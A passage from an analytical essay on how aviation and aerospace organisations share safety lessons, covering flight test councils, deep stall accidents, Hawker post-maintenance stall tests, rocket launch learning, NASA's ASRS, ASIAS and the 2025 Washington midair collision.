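Lutz also said that Gulfstream gave the council its "very first look" at the G650 accident and what the company had learned. This was not the first account, although it may have been the first that Airbus and Boeing heard directly. According to the Flight Test Safety Committee's programmes, the NTSB's lead investigator spoke about the crash at a workshop in Austria in November 2012, and two Gulfstream employees described it at the New Orleans workshop in April 2013, six months before the council met. Gulfstream may have been franker in Toulouse, but Lutz did not mention anything it disclosed only there.

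An accident outside the council had a more visible effect. For years manufacturers tested crosswind landings at Keflavik in Iceland, where the wind is strong and steady and two runways cross at right angles. On 21 July 2013 a Sukhoi Superjet crew was there to test automatic approaches. According to RNSA, Iceland's accident investigation board, the crew was practising a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away) in a crosswind with one engine shut down. Lutz said the captain advanced the throttle of the dead engine, and the aircraft sank to the ground after the captain had called for the landing gear to come up. Lutz added that the crew had started work at six the previous evening.

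The airport's operator, Isavia, then closed it to all flight testing. ATW's *Iceland's Keflavik Airport Reopens* confirms that Airbus, Boeing and other manufacturers lobbied jointly to be allowed back. Lutz said they had to go through diplomats in Paris, Washington and Iceland just to get a meeting. Isavia now allows crosswind tests after the FAA has checked the plan for safety, but still bans automatic landing tests.

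Sukhoi's competitors lost access to a valuable test site because of a mistake that none of them had made, which gave them a selfish reason to help their rivals test safely. The council regained access to the site, but Lutz did not say whether any member changed its limits on working hours or its engine-out procedures after the accident.

### The open council for electric aircraft

When electric aircraft developers began building machines large enough to carry people, their testers had no similar group. Al Lawless recalled in *The E-VTOL Flight Test Council* (2025) that start-ups typically had little background in flight testing, and that many did not know the professional societies existed. Lawless, who works for Boeing's subsidiary Aurora Flight Sciences, founded the council in mid-2020. Despite its name, it also covers conventional aeroplanes with electric or hybrid power.

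The council charges no dues and has no membership requirements. It had 230 members by late 2021, according to Lawless's *The E-VTOL Flight Test Council's Pioneering Year* (2021). AIN's *Flight Test Pilots and Engineers Share Knowledge Through New Council* (2020) reported that the FAA, its European counterpart and the US Air Force were taking part within months of the launch. Members met online every two weeks for the first 100 meetings and have met monthly since 2025.

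At a typical meeting, members hear industry news and committee updates, and a young engineer summarises a useful technical paper. Most of the remaining time goes to a talk on one subject, such as batteries, pilot qualifications or the air that rotors blow downwards. The Vertical Flight Society, the professional society that sponsors the council, keeps the recordings and reports in an online library that all participants can use. Some material also reaches people outside the council. In September 2022 the Flight Test Safety Committee's newsletter reprinted a letter from *The eVTOL Flight Test Committee* (Lawless, 2022), with slides from the council's presentations attached.

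Members have written guides for flight testers on batteries, electric motors and hydrogen. One committee spent years on how new aircraft could meet handling rules, with regulators taking part throughout, and published its recommendations in May 2024. Lawless argued that in 2020 regulators had only rough ideas about certification, and that hearing testers' questions influenced their thinking. This is plausible, but he did not name a rule that changed as a result.

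The charter asks members for "reciprocal contribution of non-proprietary information". Keeping to non-proprietary information lets the council record its meetings and admit strangers, but it also limits what members can tell each other. None of the products Lawless listed in 2025 is an account of a particular accident, although flight testers have given talks on their lessons. When Taylor Oxford asked the council for hazard analyses in 2023, some members doubted that their employers would release them.

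### Why new companies need lessons but keep quiet

A new company can learn a great deal from an older one. Boeing has decades of test reports and people who remember what went wrong, while a start-up may be running its first test of a particular kind with staff who are new to the profession. Patrick Hutchinson of Gulfstream told a Flight Test Safety Committee workshop that engineers at start-ups have traditionally lacked formal flight test training, though he said the same of civil testers at large manufacturers.

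The older companies have little experience of aircraft that depend on large batteries and many small rotors, so start-ups need to learn about these from each other. But in 2021 Lawless described an industry full of poaching and lawsuits over intellectual property, in which a company had good reason to worry about who heard what it shared.

Bad publicity is also more dangerous for a start-up with a single design than for Airbus, which has other products to sell. But silence is not always safer, since everyone may already know about a crash. Vertical Aerospace explained the failures behind its VX4 crash within about three months, which may have reassured investors more than waiting for the official report.

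### Private and public sharing compared

Small groups have practical advantages. Hutchinson and Rogerson had served together at Canada's military flight test centre, so when one was at Gulfstream and the other at Textron, they traded notes on training. The exchange needed trust between two people, but many others could use the results. At the 2023 safety workshop, people kept asking Hutchinson the same questions, and he helped start a committee that grew to more than 80 people from over 40 companies. He found that such a large group got little done, so it split into smaller ones.

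There is less evidence that privacy makes companies more candid. The members' public account includes no case in which a company told the council something it had refused to say elsewhere. Manufacturers have also described their own incidents in the open. Embraer, for example, gave a talk at the 2012 safety workshop about an incident with simulated ice on one of its aircraft. It is still reasonable to expect that privacy helps, and the members probably wouldn't hold a call every week if they learned nothing from it.

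The evidence for open sharing is somewhat better, though still limited. The Australian test pilot who escaped a dangerous oscillation had learned the lesson at a workshop that was not limited to a few companies. Large manufacturers, including Airbus, Boeing, Bombardier and Embraer, have also contributed to a public guide to functional check flights, which crews make to confirm that an aircraft's systems work properly. The guide followed a 2011 symposium with 285 attendees from 41 countries, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. The foundation warns that the advice is generic and that operators may have to adapt it, a common drawback of advice written for everyone.

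Newcomers can learn from the manufacturers' council only through what it publishes. The council encourages others to form their own groups. At the FAA's suggestion, it invited makers of large helicopters to its 2024 meeting, and they set up a separate council that year. This works well for established companies with experience to share. It would do less for a group of start-ups, who would be learning mostly from other beginners. The manufacturers' council and the electric aircraft group also seem to have little contact. Lewandowski said he did not know much about the electric aircraft group, and the liaisons that Lawless listed in 2021 did not include the manufacturers' council.

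Britain has tried a compromise. In 2021 its Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) helped set up a safety group for companies that make or plan to fly eVTOLs, including Vertical Aerospace, Joby and Bristow Helicopters. Bristow could bring decades of helicopter experience. AIN's *UK Regulator Forms eVTOL Aircraft Safety Group* (2021) reported that the group would operate outside the regulator's usual oversight. The CAA promised on its *eVTOL Safety Leadership Group* page to publish information about the group's meetings and their outcomes, so outsiders would see at least some of the results. Before the first meeting, the group's co-chair from the CAA told FlightGlobal that he hoped developers would share information despite concerns about intellectual property.

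### Competition law

Competition law generally allows rivals to cooperate on safety, but they run a risk if they also exchange prices or delivery plans, or use the group to keep a competitor out of the market. Neither Lawless's articles nor the manufacturers' talk explains how the councils deal with this. The electric aircraft council is partly protected because anyone can attend, members leave out proprietary information, and the library keeps a record of what they discussed.

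The manufacturers' council has more reason to be careful about competition law. Its members, who include the world's two largest airliner makers, talk privately every week and propose changes to rules that their competitors must also follow. Aviation regulators attend the quarterly meetings, which helps, but they do not join the weekly calls or enforce competition law. By contrast, the FAA's formal advisory committee announces its meetings and opens them to the public, as in the FAA's *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee Meeting on Transport Airplane and Engine Issues* (2012).

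The council could publish its membership terms, its rules on forbidden subjects and a summary of each proposal it makes to regulators, all without revealing what any company said about its own aircraft. For the engine-cut proposal, it could also publish the number of aircraft models compared and the results without names, so that manufacturers outside the council could check them against their own tests.

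## Whether shared lessons prevent repeat accidents in stall tests and rocket launches

One way to test whether sharing lessons prevents accidents is to follow a single hazard over decades and check, after each crash, whether anyone already knew how to prevent it. The deep stall is a good choice because engineers understand it well and several manufacturers have lost aircraft to it.

A wing usually stalls when it meets the air at an angle of 15 to 20 degrees. On most aircraft the pilot can lower the nose to make the wing lift again. Some jets have their engines at the back and the tailplane (the small horizontal wing) on top of the fin. If such a jet goes far past the stall, slow, disturbed air from its wing and engines flows over the tailplane, and the elevators, the hinged surfaces that raise and lower the nose, lose most of their effect. In a "locked-in" deep stall the aircraft settles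 at 40 to 50 degrees to the airflow and the pilot cannot lower the nose. The aircraft may look almost level, but it is falling so steeply that the air meets the wing from below.

### The One-Eleven and its American rivals

On 22 October 1963 seven people took off from Wisley, in southern England, to test stalls in the prototype of the One-Eleven, an airliner made by the British Aircraft Corporation (BAC). They had loaded it as tail-heavy as its limits then allowed, which makes the nose harder to lower. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, they completed four stalls with the flaps up and then lowered the flaps for a fifth. When the pilot tried to recover, the elevators responded at first but then floated fully up, even though he was pushing hard on the control column. The aircraft fell nearly level at about 180 feet per second, and the crash killed everyone aboard.

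The danger was known in outline before the One-Eleven crash, but few people in the airliner business seem to have thought it urgent. *Aerodynamic Design Features of the DC-9*, by two Douglas engineers (Shevell and Schaufele, 1966), says that engineers had known for some time that certain T-tailed designs became unstable well beyond the stall. Engineers had paid little attention because airliners almost never stall outside tests, and they expected any sensible pilot to recover early. Britain had also lost a Victor bomber with a high tail to a "stable stall" in March 1962.

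The details of the crash spread quickly. A textbook passage in the Flight Test Safety Committee's *F.T. Accidents 2*, part of Houle's archive, describes them as "widely disseminated" and credits them with prompting new wind tunnel tests of aircraft under development, including the Douglas DC-9. The passage misdates the crash to 1965, but Shevell and Schaufele, who ran the aerodynamics section at Douglas, also recalled that the accident set off studies of extreme angles of attack all over the world.

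It is less clear how much BAC itself told its rivals. In *Deep Stall?*, on a pilots' forum, Jhieminga (2002) wrote that several BAC employees visited Boeing, Douglas and others to explain their data and experience. This is plausible, but he was writing almost 40 years later and did not name the visitors. Shevell and Schaufele do not mention a visit, and Douglas could have learned much from the official investigation.

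What Douglas did is well documented. Its early wind tunnel tests showed that when the DC-9 was tail-heavy, the pilot might not be able to lower the nose from a deep stall. At an angle of 35 degrees, the airflow over most of the tailplane had lost up to 80% of its dynamic pressure, which determines how much force the surface can produce. After testing many alternatives, Douglas made three main changes:

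- It extended the tailplane's span by about 20%, which put the tips in stronger airflow.
- It fitted a small fin under each wing, called a vortilon. Near the stall, this creates a swirl of air over the wing that helps the nose to drop.
- It added hydraulic power to drive the elevators down when the pilot pushes hard at extreme angles.

The hydraulic system addressed the problem that the One-Eleven's crew had faced. According to a contributor to another forum thread, *One-Eleven crashes*, BAC similarly fitted its own aircraft with fully powered elevators, reshaped the front of the wing and added a stick pusher, which automatically moves the control column forward to prevent a stall.

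Douglas then flew more than 1,800 stalls, at angles of up to 28 degrees, which showed that the DC-9 resisted entering a deep stall. The evidence that it could recover from one still came from the wind tunnel and simulator. Even so, this is a well-documented case of one company's accident changing a competitor's aircraft. The crash killed seven people and BAC could not have hidden it, so the case is better evidence for learning from accidents than for voluntary disclosure.

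Boeing's response to the One-Eleven crash is harder to establish. Its T-tailed 727 was already flying at the time. According to Flight International, the British regulator's chief test pilot, D. P. Davies, insisted on stick pushers for 727s registered in Britain, after having them fitted to the One-Eleven and the Trident. Boeing probably disagreed with him, or he would not have needed to insist. But it may have had good reasons to think the 727 safe without a pusher, so the disagreement does not prove that Boeing ignored the crash.

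A page called *deep stall* on a personal website describes a possible near miss at Boeing. Boeing test pilot Lew Wallick told of an "exciting event and recovery" while flying the 727 with an FAA pilot during certification. People believed it was a brush with deep stall, but he never gave the details in public. The story is second-hand and undated, but the 727 first flew in February 1963 and the FAA certified it that December, so the event could have come before the One-Eleven crash. If it did, a warning to BAC might have saved seven lives.

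### The Trident in 1966

On 3 June 1966 Hawker Siddeley sent up a newly built Trident, another British T-tailed airliner, for a routine test before delivery. The manufacturer already knew about deep stall and had protected the aircraft against it with a stick shaker, which warned pilots when they were close to a stall, and a system that then automatically pushed the nose down.

The official report, quoted in the forum thread *Revisiting the HS Trident Deep Stall accident in 1966*, describes three successful checks of the shaker, which operated at 102 knots, and the recovery system, which operated at 93. For the fourth run, the agreed test schedule required the crew to switch both systems off. The aircraft slowed by more than a knot per second, and the crew did not start to recover until the speed was below the schedule's limit. One of them radioed that they were in a "superstall", another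 name for a deep stall. The Trident went into a flat spin and all four people aboard died.

The radio call shows that the crew knew what had happened to them. Another account of the One-Eleven crash would probably have made little difference, because Hawker Siddeley had already applied its lesson. But the protection was removed for the test, leaving only a speed limit, which the crew missed.

A better test method might have helped more. A contributor to the same thread described later tests of the BAe 146, a British regional jet. Testers fitted an extra gauge showing the angle of the air at the wing and stopped the test if the shaker or pusher did not operate at the expected angle. This gives the crew a clear reason to stop before reaching the dangerous region. Another company could copy the method without learning anything confidential about the BAe 146.

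Airline crews could disable the protection too. In 1972 someone on a British European Airways Trident switched off the recovery system after it had pushed the nose down three times. The aircraft soon entered a deep stall and all 118 people aboard died, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

### The Challenger in 1980

Canadair's Challenger, a business jet with a T-tail, had a parachute in its tail for stall tests. On 3 April 1980 the prototype entered a deep stall at 17,000 feet and both engines stopped. The crew opened the parachute, which got the aircraft out of the stall, but they could not release the parachute or restart the engines. One of the test pilots did not get out in time and died in the crash.

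The parachute worked against the deep stall, as intended, but then contributed to a different kind of accident. Canadair had clearly prepared for a deep stall, but it lacked a reliable way to release the parachute and keep or regain engine power. A simple count of accidents would still record this as another failure to learn from the One-Eleven.

Details like these belong in a hazard database. The old NASA database did cover stall-recovery parachutes, but it opened 27 years after Canadair's Challenger crash. Canadair could learn from its own crash without a competitor releasing anything, yet in July 1993 it lost a CRJ-100, a regional jet developed from the Challenger, to a deep stall during a test.

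### The Hawker stall tests

In the recent accidents in Hawker business jets, the crews again stalled the aircraft on purpose and could not recover. Unlike the crews in the earlier accidents, they were not test pilots. The accidents involved rolls and spins, and the NTSB does not call them deep stalls.

Mechanics remove the front edges of a Hawker's wings during a routine inspection every four years. A pilot must then stall the aircraft in flight before it returns to service, because errors of a few hundredths of an inch in refitting some parts can make it stall without warning or roll violently. Even an experienced Hawker pilot may never have stalled one, because the stick shaker and pusher are meant to prevent stalls in normal flying.

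The NTSB's *Establish Pilot Training and Experience Qualification Criteria and Stall Test Plan* (2026) traces the problem back more than 30 years. These are the events during stall tests after maintenance:

| Date | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 or earlier | A Hawker 125-800 with bent vortex generators (small fins on the wing) stalled without warning and rolled | The manufacturer issued a leaflet telling operators to straighten or replace bent fins |
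| March 2005 | A Hawker 800XP, also with bent fins, rolled three times and lost about 3,000 feet | The manufacturer revised its stall instructions, but did not make clear which manual they belonged in |
| May 2006 | A BAE 125-800A with frost on its wing rolled repeatedly and lost about 11,000 feet in 30 seconds | The manufacturer, by then Raytheon Aircraft, wrote a syllabus for stall training |
| February 2024 | A Hawker 900XP, probably with ice on its wings, spun into the ground in Utah, killing both pilots | The NTSB investigated |
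| October 2025 | A Hawker 800XP crashed in Michigan, killing both pilots and a maintenance representative | The NTSB issued urgent recommendations the following January |

The manufacturer had publicised the defect in a leaflet in 1993, but that alone did not remove it, and the 2005 crew encountered it. In 2006 a mechanic on board saw the frost and told the pilots, who continued the test. They may not have understood how little frost it takes to impair the wing's performance.

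Raytheon's syllabus, which explained how to prepare for stall tests and how to recover, was the most valuable result of the earlier events. But Raytheon included it only in an internal procedure for its production test pilots, not in the manuals that owners and their pilots used. The company may have assumed that specialists would always do the tests. Fear of helping a competitor does not explain the decision well, since the people who needed the syllabus were flying Raytheon aircraft.

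The Utah pilots had practised recognising and avoiding stalls in a simulator, and one had been second-in-command on a stall test four years earlier. When the aircraft rolled, they applied full power and pulled the control column all the way back, which made the stall and spin worse. Their manual mentioned moving the elevators to lower the nose, but it had no recovery checklist and contained only general advice to prepare for an unusual attitude.

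Experienced pilots had much better methods. AIN (2026) reported that Gary Grommet, a former Hawker chief test pilot, has flown more than 400 of these tests. He inspected the fins himself, stayed clear of ice, usually flew between 14,000 and 16,000 feet, and told the other pilot to expect the ground to fill the windscreen. A former production test pilot told the NTSB that no school teaches these tests and that he had learned by flying with colleagues. That training ended when the factory stopped building the aircraft. The design approval also had several owners before Textron Aviation acquired it in 2016.

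General warnings were also available. The Flight Safety Foundation's 2012 guide to functional check flights warned that "it is not safe to assume that any pilot is qualified" to fly them. Bombardier had written a manual for stall tests on some of its Learjets, with training requirements and recovery techniques. Textron, Rogerson's employer, was well connected to the flight test community. But the Flight Test Safety Committee's workshop and newsletter are for people who test aircraft for a living, and a company crew that flies one such test every few years has little reason to follow them.

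Lack of awareness may not have been the only problem. The maintenance company gave the Michigan crew a list of experienced test pilots for hire. One AIN article reported that the crew could not get hold of one, whereas AIN's *Seven Urgent NTSB Recommendations Target Hawker Stall Tests* described them as choosing to fly despite the offer. If the crew did try to hire one, a warning that the test needed a specialist would not have been enough, because they also needed an available specialist or permission to wait.

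The NTSB addressed five of its seven urgent recommendations to Textron, asking it to set training standards for the pilots, write a proper test plan, review its other models, improve the manuals and alert owners. In another, it asked the FAA to make Textron complete the first three of these. In the last, it asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade group, to tell its members about the accidents and warn them that ordinary pilot training is not enough for these tests.

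The warning went out quickly. On 15 January, 13 days after the date of the NTSB's report, NBAA (2026) published a statement supporting the recommendations. It also posted an NTSB notice (2026) explaining the danger. NATA, another trade association, had already passed on the warning in *NTSB Recommends Specialized Pilot Training for Hawker Stall Test Flights* (2026).

A trade association can reach busy owners who would never search an accident archive, but only if they belong to it or read its news. The aircraft that crashed in Michigan belonged to a Mexican charter company. Textron is better placed to contact the owners of all the affected models, about 1,188 aircraft worldwide. The notice also can't replace the training that Raytheon kept in-house. It would help most by persuading owners to hire someone like Grommet.

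### What rocket launches add

A hand-picked series of crashes can show how a lesson got lost, but not how often lessons are passed on successfully. For that, researchers need many events and a consistent measure of success, and rocket launches provide both. Near misses in flight test draw little attention and are easy to conceal, whereas launch failures are "high profile and hard to conceal", according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

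Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, estimated separately how past successes and failures affected the later performance of organisations that launch rockets into orbit. They found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. The size of a failure and the organisation's earlier experience also affected how much it learned.

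One likely reason is that failures get more attention. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Few organisations would study a successful mission as thoroughly, even one that nearly ended in disaster.

Based on the study, Desai advised managers to analyse small failures and near misses and to encourage "the open sharing of information" about them, as reported in *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010). This advice is sensible and would suit the flight test community, but it goes further than the study's main findings. As Madsen and Desai summarise them, the findings do not separate the failures an organisation suffered itself from those it watched a competitor suffer, so a company might learn a great deal from its own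 failures but very little from a competitor's.

Studies of this kind can't easily separate the effect of a company's own failures from the effect of failures at other companies. Suppose an industry has had 100 failures, 20 at company A and 5 at company B. Company A has then seen 80 failures elsewhere and company B has seen 95. Because the total is the same for both, A's 15 additional failures of its own mean that it has seen 15 fewer elsewhere. If A improves faster, its own failures may have taught it more, or other companies' failures may have taught it less, and comparing the two companies doesn't show which.

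Comparing different years does not solve the problem, because an industry's running total of failures can only rise. If better technology alone made rockets more reliable, failures would still become less common as that total rose.

Researchers can also mistake luck for learning. A rocket that always has a one-in-ten chance of failing will still succeed nine times out of ten on the launch after a failure, and a researcher who looked only at those launches could think it had improved. Desai remarks that older airlines, which have more experience of failure, have fewer accidents. This evidence has a related weakness, because airlines that handled failure badly may have gone out of business before they could become old.

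If some manufacturers joined a safety council years before others, a fairer test would compare the change in their accident rates with the change at companies that had not yet joined. This won't work soon, because flight test has too few accidents and no reliable count of flights. Near misses would give researchers more data, if companies recorded them the same way before and after joining.

Rocketry has repeat accidents too. The Space Review describes an Atlas missile that caught up with the payload it had released, and a Thor missile that later ran into its payload for the same reason. About 40 years afterwards, on the third launch of SpaceX's Falcon 1, leftover thrust pushed the first stage into the second just after they separated.

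The general lesson was decades old, and SpaceX could have learned from an old report to measure the leftover thrust before choosing when to separate the stages. But the Falcon had a new engine with a different cooling system, so no old report could have included the right delay for it. After the failure SpaceX had the figure it needed, and its next Falcon 1 reached orbit.

### The accidents that did not happen

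Sharing failed to prevent every crash in the deep stall and Hawker histories, so a list of repeat accidents will make sharing look less effective than it is. Success stories like the Australian test pilot's have the opposite bias.

Although the DC-9 turned out well, it is hard to be sure that shared lessons were the reason. The crash of BAC's One-Eleven prototype led to more research, and Douglas changed the DC-9's design. But Douglas was already testing models in wind tunnels and might have found the problem without the crash. Later T-tailed jets also had stick pushers, sometimes because a regulator required them, so sharing between companies doesn't fully explain their safety.

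Launch statistics also cannot identify a particular launch that would have failed without a competitor's warning, although they can show that failures became less common as organisations gained experience. The closest substitute for such proof is a team's record, made at the time, of which outside lesson it used, what it had planned to do before, and what it changed. Shevell and Schaufele left such a record for the DC-9, and it is more informative than the many later accounts that say only that the industry learned from the One-Eleven.

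## Safety sharing among airlines and nuclear operators

Volunteers do much of the sharing in flight test and pay for it largely with the surplus from a workshop. US airlines and nuclear operators have permanent staff, steady funding and far more events to learn from. In both industries, the main schemes began after a disaster very similar to one that another crew had narrowly avoided earlier.

### The near miss before TWA Flight 514

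One night in October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood their clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The magazine Aviation Safety reported that the crew discovered this after landing and told United's new safety awareness programme, which sent a notice to all the company's pilots.

Six weeks later, on 1 December, a controller cleared TWA Flight 514 for the same approach while the Boeing 727 was still 44 nautical miles from Dulles. The crew took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet, an altitude that was safe only closer to the airport. The aircraft hit Mount Weather in Virginia, and all 92 people aboard died.

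The NTSB's *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) lists the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause of the crash. According to AeroSafety World's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’*, the investigators also blamed unclear air traffic procedures and found that the FAA had known about the confusing terminology for several years.

The usual account is that the warning never left United. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes an industry with no system for passing such details to other airlines. Linda Connell, who ran the reporting system that NASA later set up, gave a different account in AOPA's *Secret is safe*. She said United had told the FAA about the confusion, and the agency "didn't know what to do with the information". If she is right, the warning reached the organisation best placed to fix the problem,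 which did nothing with it. The NTSB's finding about the terminology makes her account more plausible.

### Why pilots send their reports to NASA

The FAA set up its own reporting programme in May 1975 and received no reports in the first six months. Pilots had reason not to report, since the FAA can fine them or suspend their licences. Their union, the Air Line Pilots Association, told the FAA that someone else had to receive the reports, and proposed NASA. NASA had no power to punish anyone, and its Ames Research Center in California already had researchers studying human error.

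The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, with the FAA paying and NASA running it. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites reports from pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers "or any other person".

The FAA also gives people a personal reason to report. It may still find that someone broke a rule, but under the conditions in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* it will not impose a fine or suspension if:

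- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

A separate regulation stops the FAA from using the reports themselves as evidence for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. About 42% of reports have nothing to do with breaking a rule, so immunity isn't the only motive for reporting. In the other 58% or so, the reporter may have been at least partly seeking protection.

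Two analysts read each report within five working days. They may call the reporter to clear up details, and they combine reports of the same event. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name on it as proof of filing, and destroys the original. Some reports in the public database give the airport as "ZZZ", a placeholder code. By 2018 the programme had received more than a million reports and, by its own account, had never revealed a reporter's identity.

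This works better for airlines than it would for flight test. Thousands of crews fly the same types of aircraft to the same airports, so a report without names could have come from any of them, whereas a report about a prototype would identify the only company that flies it. Airline pilots also report as individuals, so they do not need the company approval that delayed contributions to the flight test database. Test pilots can write to NASA too, but a secrecy agreement might prohibit them from including the technical details that other testers need.

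### Ten thousand reports a month

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA says it now usually receives more than 10,000 a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots. It has received over 2.3 million reports since 1976.

Only about 7% of reports appeared in the online database as of 2018, because analysts choose which ones are worth coding in detail. They also send alerts about urgent problems to whoever can fix them. In February 2026 they issued 36, or roughly one for every 250 reports received that month.

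NASA cannot make anybody act on an alert. Connell explained in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that ASRS does not even monitor whether recipients act, because people might stop reporting if they thought it was taking sides. Some recipients do respond. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could mistake for part of a taxiway. In California, reports about blinding light from a solar power plant eventually led the plant to change how it positioned its mirrors.

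ASRS reports also helped show why controllers should give an altitude to maintain before saying "cleared for the approach". Stating the altitude first addresses the misunderstanding on TWA 514. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

It is uncertain whether such a system would have saved TWA 514. Analysts working at today's speed would have read United's report within a week, leaving about five weeks to warn others. Alerting only the FAA might have achieved little if the agency had already heard from United. TWA's pilots would have had a better chance if the warning had also gone to other airlines, as it now can through NASA's newsletter and public database.

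### How airlines pool their flight data

ASRS depends on somebody noticing a problem and deciding to report it. Since October 2007 airlines have also pooled recordings from their aircraft through the FAA-funded Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS). The recordings can reveal problems that crews never noticed or thought too minor to report.

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data. Airlines send it flight recordings and the reports that employees file under company safety programmes. MITRE removes identifying details and combines the material with radar, weather and airport data. Members can then compare themselves with the rest of the industry. *Sharing the Wealth* (Rosenkrans, 2013) described how Paul Morell, then head of safety at US Airways, could check whether a problem his crews had at one airport also affected other airlines there.

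Membership grew from 42 organisations in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). By then the programme had digital data from more than 32 million flights. But PSA Airlines, a regional carrier in the American Airlines group, told investigators that its data took three to six months to appear on the members' screens.

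Airlines take part on the condition that nobody uses the confidential data to judge an individual contributor's performance. The NTSB may request information only about particular US airline accidents, and it needs approval from the programme's executive board to obtain or publish it. Rosenkrans gave the example of an airliner that runs off the end of a runway because the crew was slow to deploy the spoilers, wing panels that help the aircraft stop. The NTSB could not use the pooled data to show that other crews were usually quicker. This restriction keeps airlines contributing, but it can also exclude useful evidence from a public accident report.

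### From pooled data to fewer deaths

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) turns this evidence into action. The government and the industry formed it in the late 1990s, with the aim of cutting the risk of death on US airlines by 80% in ten years. The process now has three stages:

1. ASIAS analysts, or safety managers at a confidential twice-yearly meeting called InfoShare, identify a hazard.
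2. CAST agrees on a remedy, such as new training or a change to a procedure, and its members put it into practice.
3. ASIAS checks whether the warning signs become less common.

Flight test most clearly lacks the third stage. Airlines have too few crashes to judge a remedy by crashes alone, so they count events that could lead to one. These include alerts that an aircraft is too close to the ground, and unstable approaches, in which the speed, height or descent rate is wrong shortly before landing. A change in how often these events happen can show up within months.

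ASIAS has also done this outside the United States. In 2012 it began sharing its American members' experience at 22 airports with a safety group for Latin America and the Caribbean. By early 2013 the group had adopted 11 of CAST's remedies and planned to adopt 33. An FAA official told Rosenkrans that the arrangement had been very successful, but Rosenkrans's article gives no figures for the change at those airports.

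The best-known claim for CAST is that the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The FAA credits the team's work together with new aircraft, new regulations and other activities, so it does not attribute the whole fall to sharing. ASIAS can explain hardly any of the fall, because it opened near the end of the period. CAST's early work drew mainly on investigations of past accidents, which were already public.

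Better equipment would have saved lives without safety sharing, because a cockpit warning works even if the crew has never heard of the accident that inspired it. Early ground-proximity warning systems, which the FAA required airlines to install after TWA 514, often gave little notice of rising terrain. Honeywell's improved version, available from 1997, compares the aircraft's position with a map of terrain and obstacles. AeroSafety World reported Honeywell's own count of 20 airliners saved in the system's first five years.

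The effects of sharing are also hard to separate from those of technology. An accident investigation can lead a regulator to require new equipment, and CAST can encourage airlines to install it sooner.

### The 2025 collision over Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a PSA Airlines jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The helicopter was flying south beside the Potomac River on a published path called Route 4, and the jet was approaching runway 33 from across the river.

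Even when everyone followed the rules, a helicopter flying over the eastern bank at the recommended maximum of 200 feet would have only about 75 feet of vertical separation from an aircraft on the normal approach to that runway. Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see the airliners and avoid them. The Army pilots said they had the jet in sight, but they were probably looking at a different aircraft or had not yet identified the jet.

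The danger appeared in several sets of records before the crash. The table is based on the NTSB report and Homendy's (2026) analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, her testimony to Congress as the agency's chairwoman.

| Records | What they contained | Why they did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' reports, February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters | They were among 16,116 reports about the airport |
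| Radar data available to ASIAS, October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter were within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | ASIAS did not actively monitor these figures before the crash |
| A separate FAA radar system, January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes | The FAA used the system mainly to study efficiency |
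| Traffic alerts in airliners, 2021 to 2024 | 5,328 alerts caused by helicopters | About half the airliners using the airport did not save such alerts for analysis |
| Army near-miss reports, October 2019 to February 2025 | None near the airport | Few pilots used the reporting system |

The figure of 15,214 overstates the danger. It amounts to 1.6% of airline flights at the airport and includes times when a pilot could see the other aircraft and had agreed to stay clear. The FAA had no standard definition of "too close". In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), the head of the NTSB's data group noted that early and later estimates of these encounters conflicted. An analyst would have needed to separate the dangerous encounters from a great deal of normal traffic.

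Airliners carry a system that first announces "Traffic, traffic" and, if the danger grows, tells the pilots to climb or descend. To prevent false alarms, it suppresses these stronger warnings when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet. The collision near Reagan National happened at about 278 feet. ASIAS had found some risk from helicopters near two bridges, but the suppressed warnings hid the danger closer to the runway. Comparing the airport's warning rate with the national average would even have been reassuring, because the system gave the stronger warnings 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near Reagan National and 21.7 times nationally.

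### People who had already seen the danger

The NTSB's investigators knew which runway and helicopter route to search for, but controllers in the airport tower had identified the same place years earlier, without that hindsight. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area, and a group of controllers proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. Members of the group recalled that senior FAA managers gave them little explanation for why this did not happen.

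The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart to make pilots more careful. The agency refused because "hotspot" was a term for places on the ground and did not fit its chart specification.

The public ASRS database contained a pilot's report from April 2024, nine months before the crash. While the pilot was landing from the other direction, the collision warning system had shown a helicopter about 300 feet below, which the controller had not mentioned. The pilot suggested better separation from helicopters along the river, perhaps by timing the approaches.

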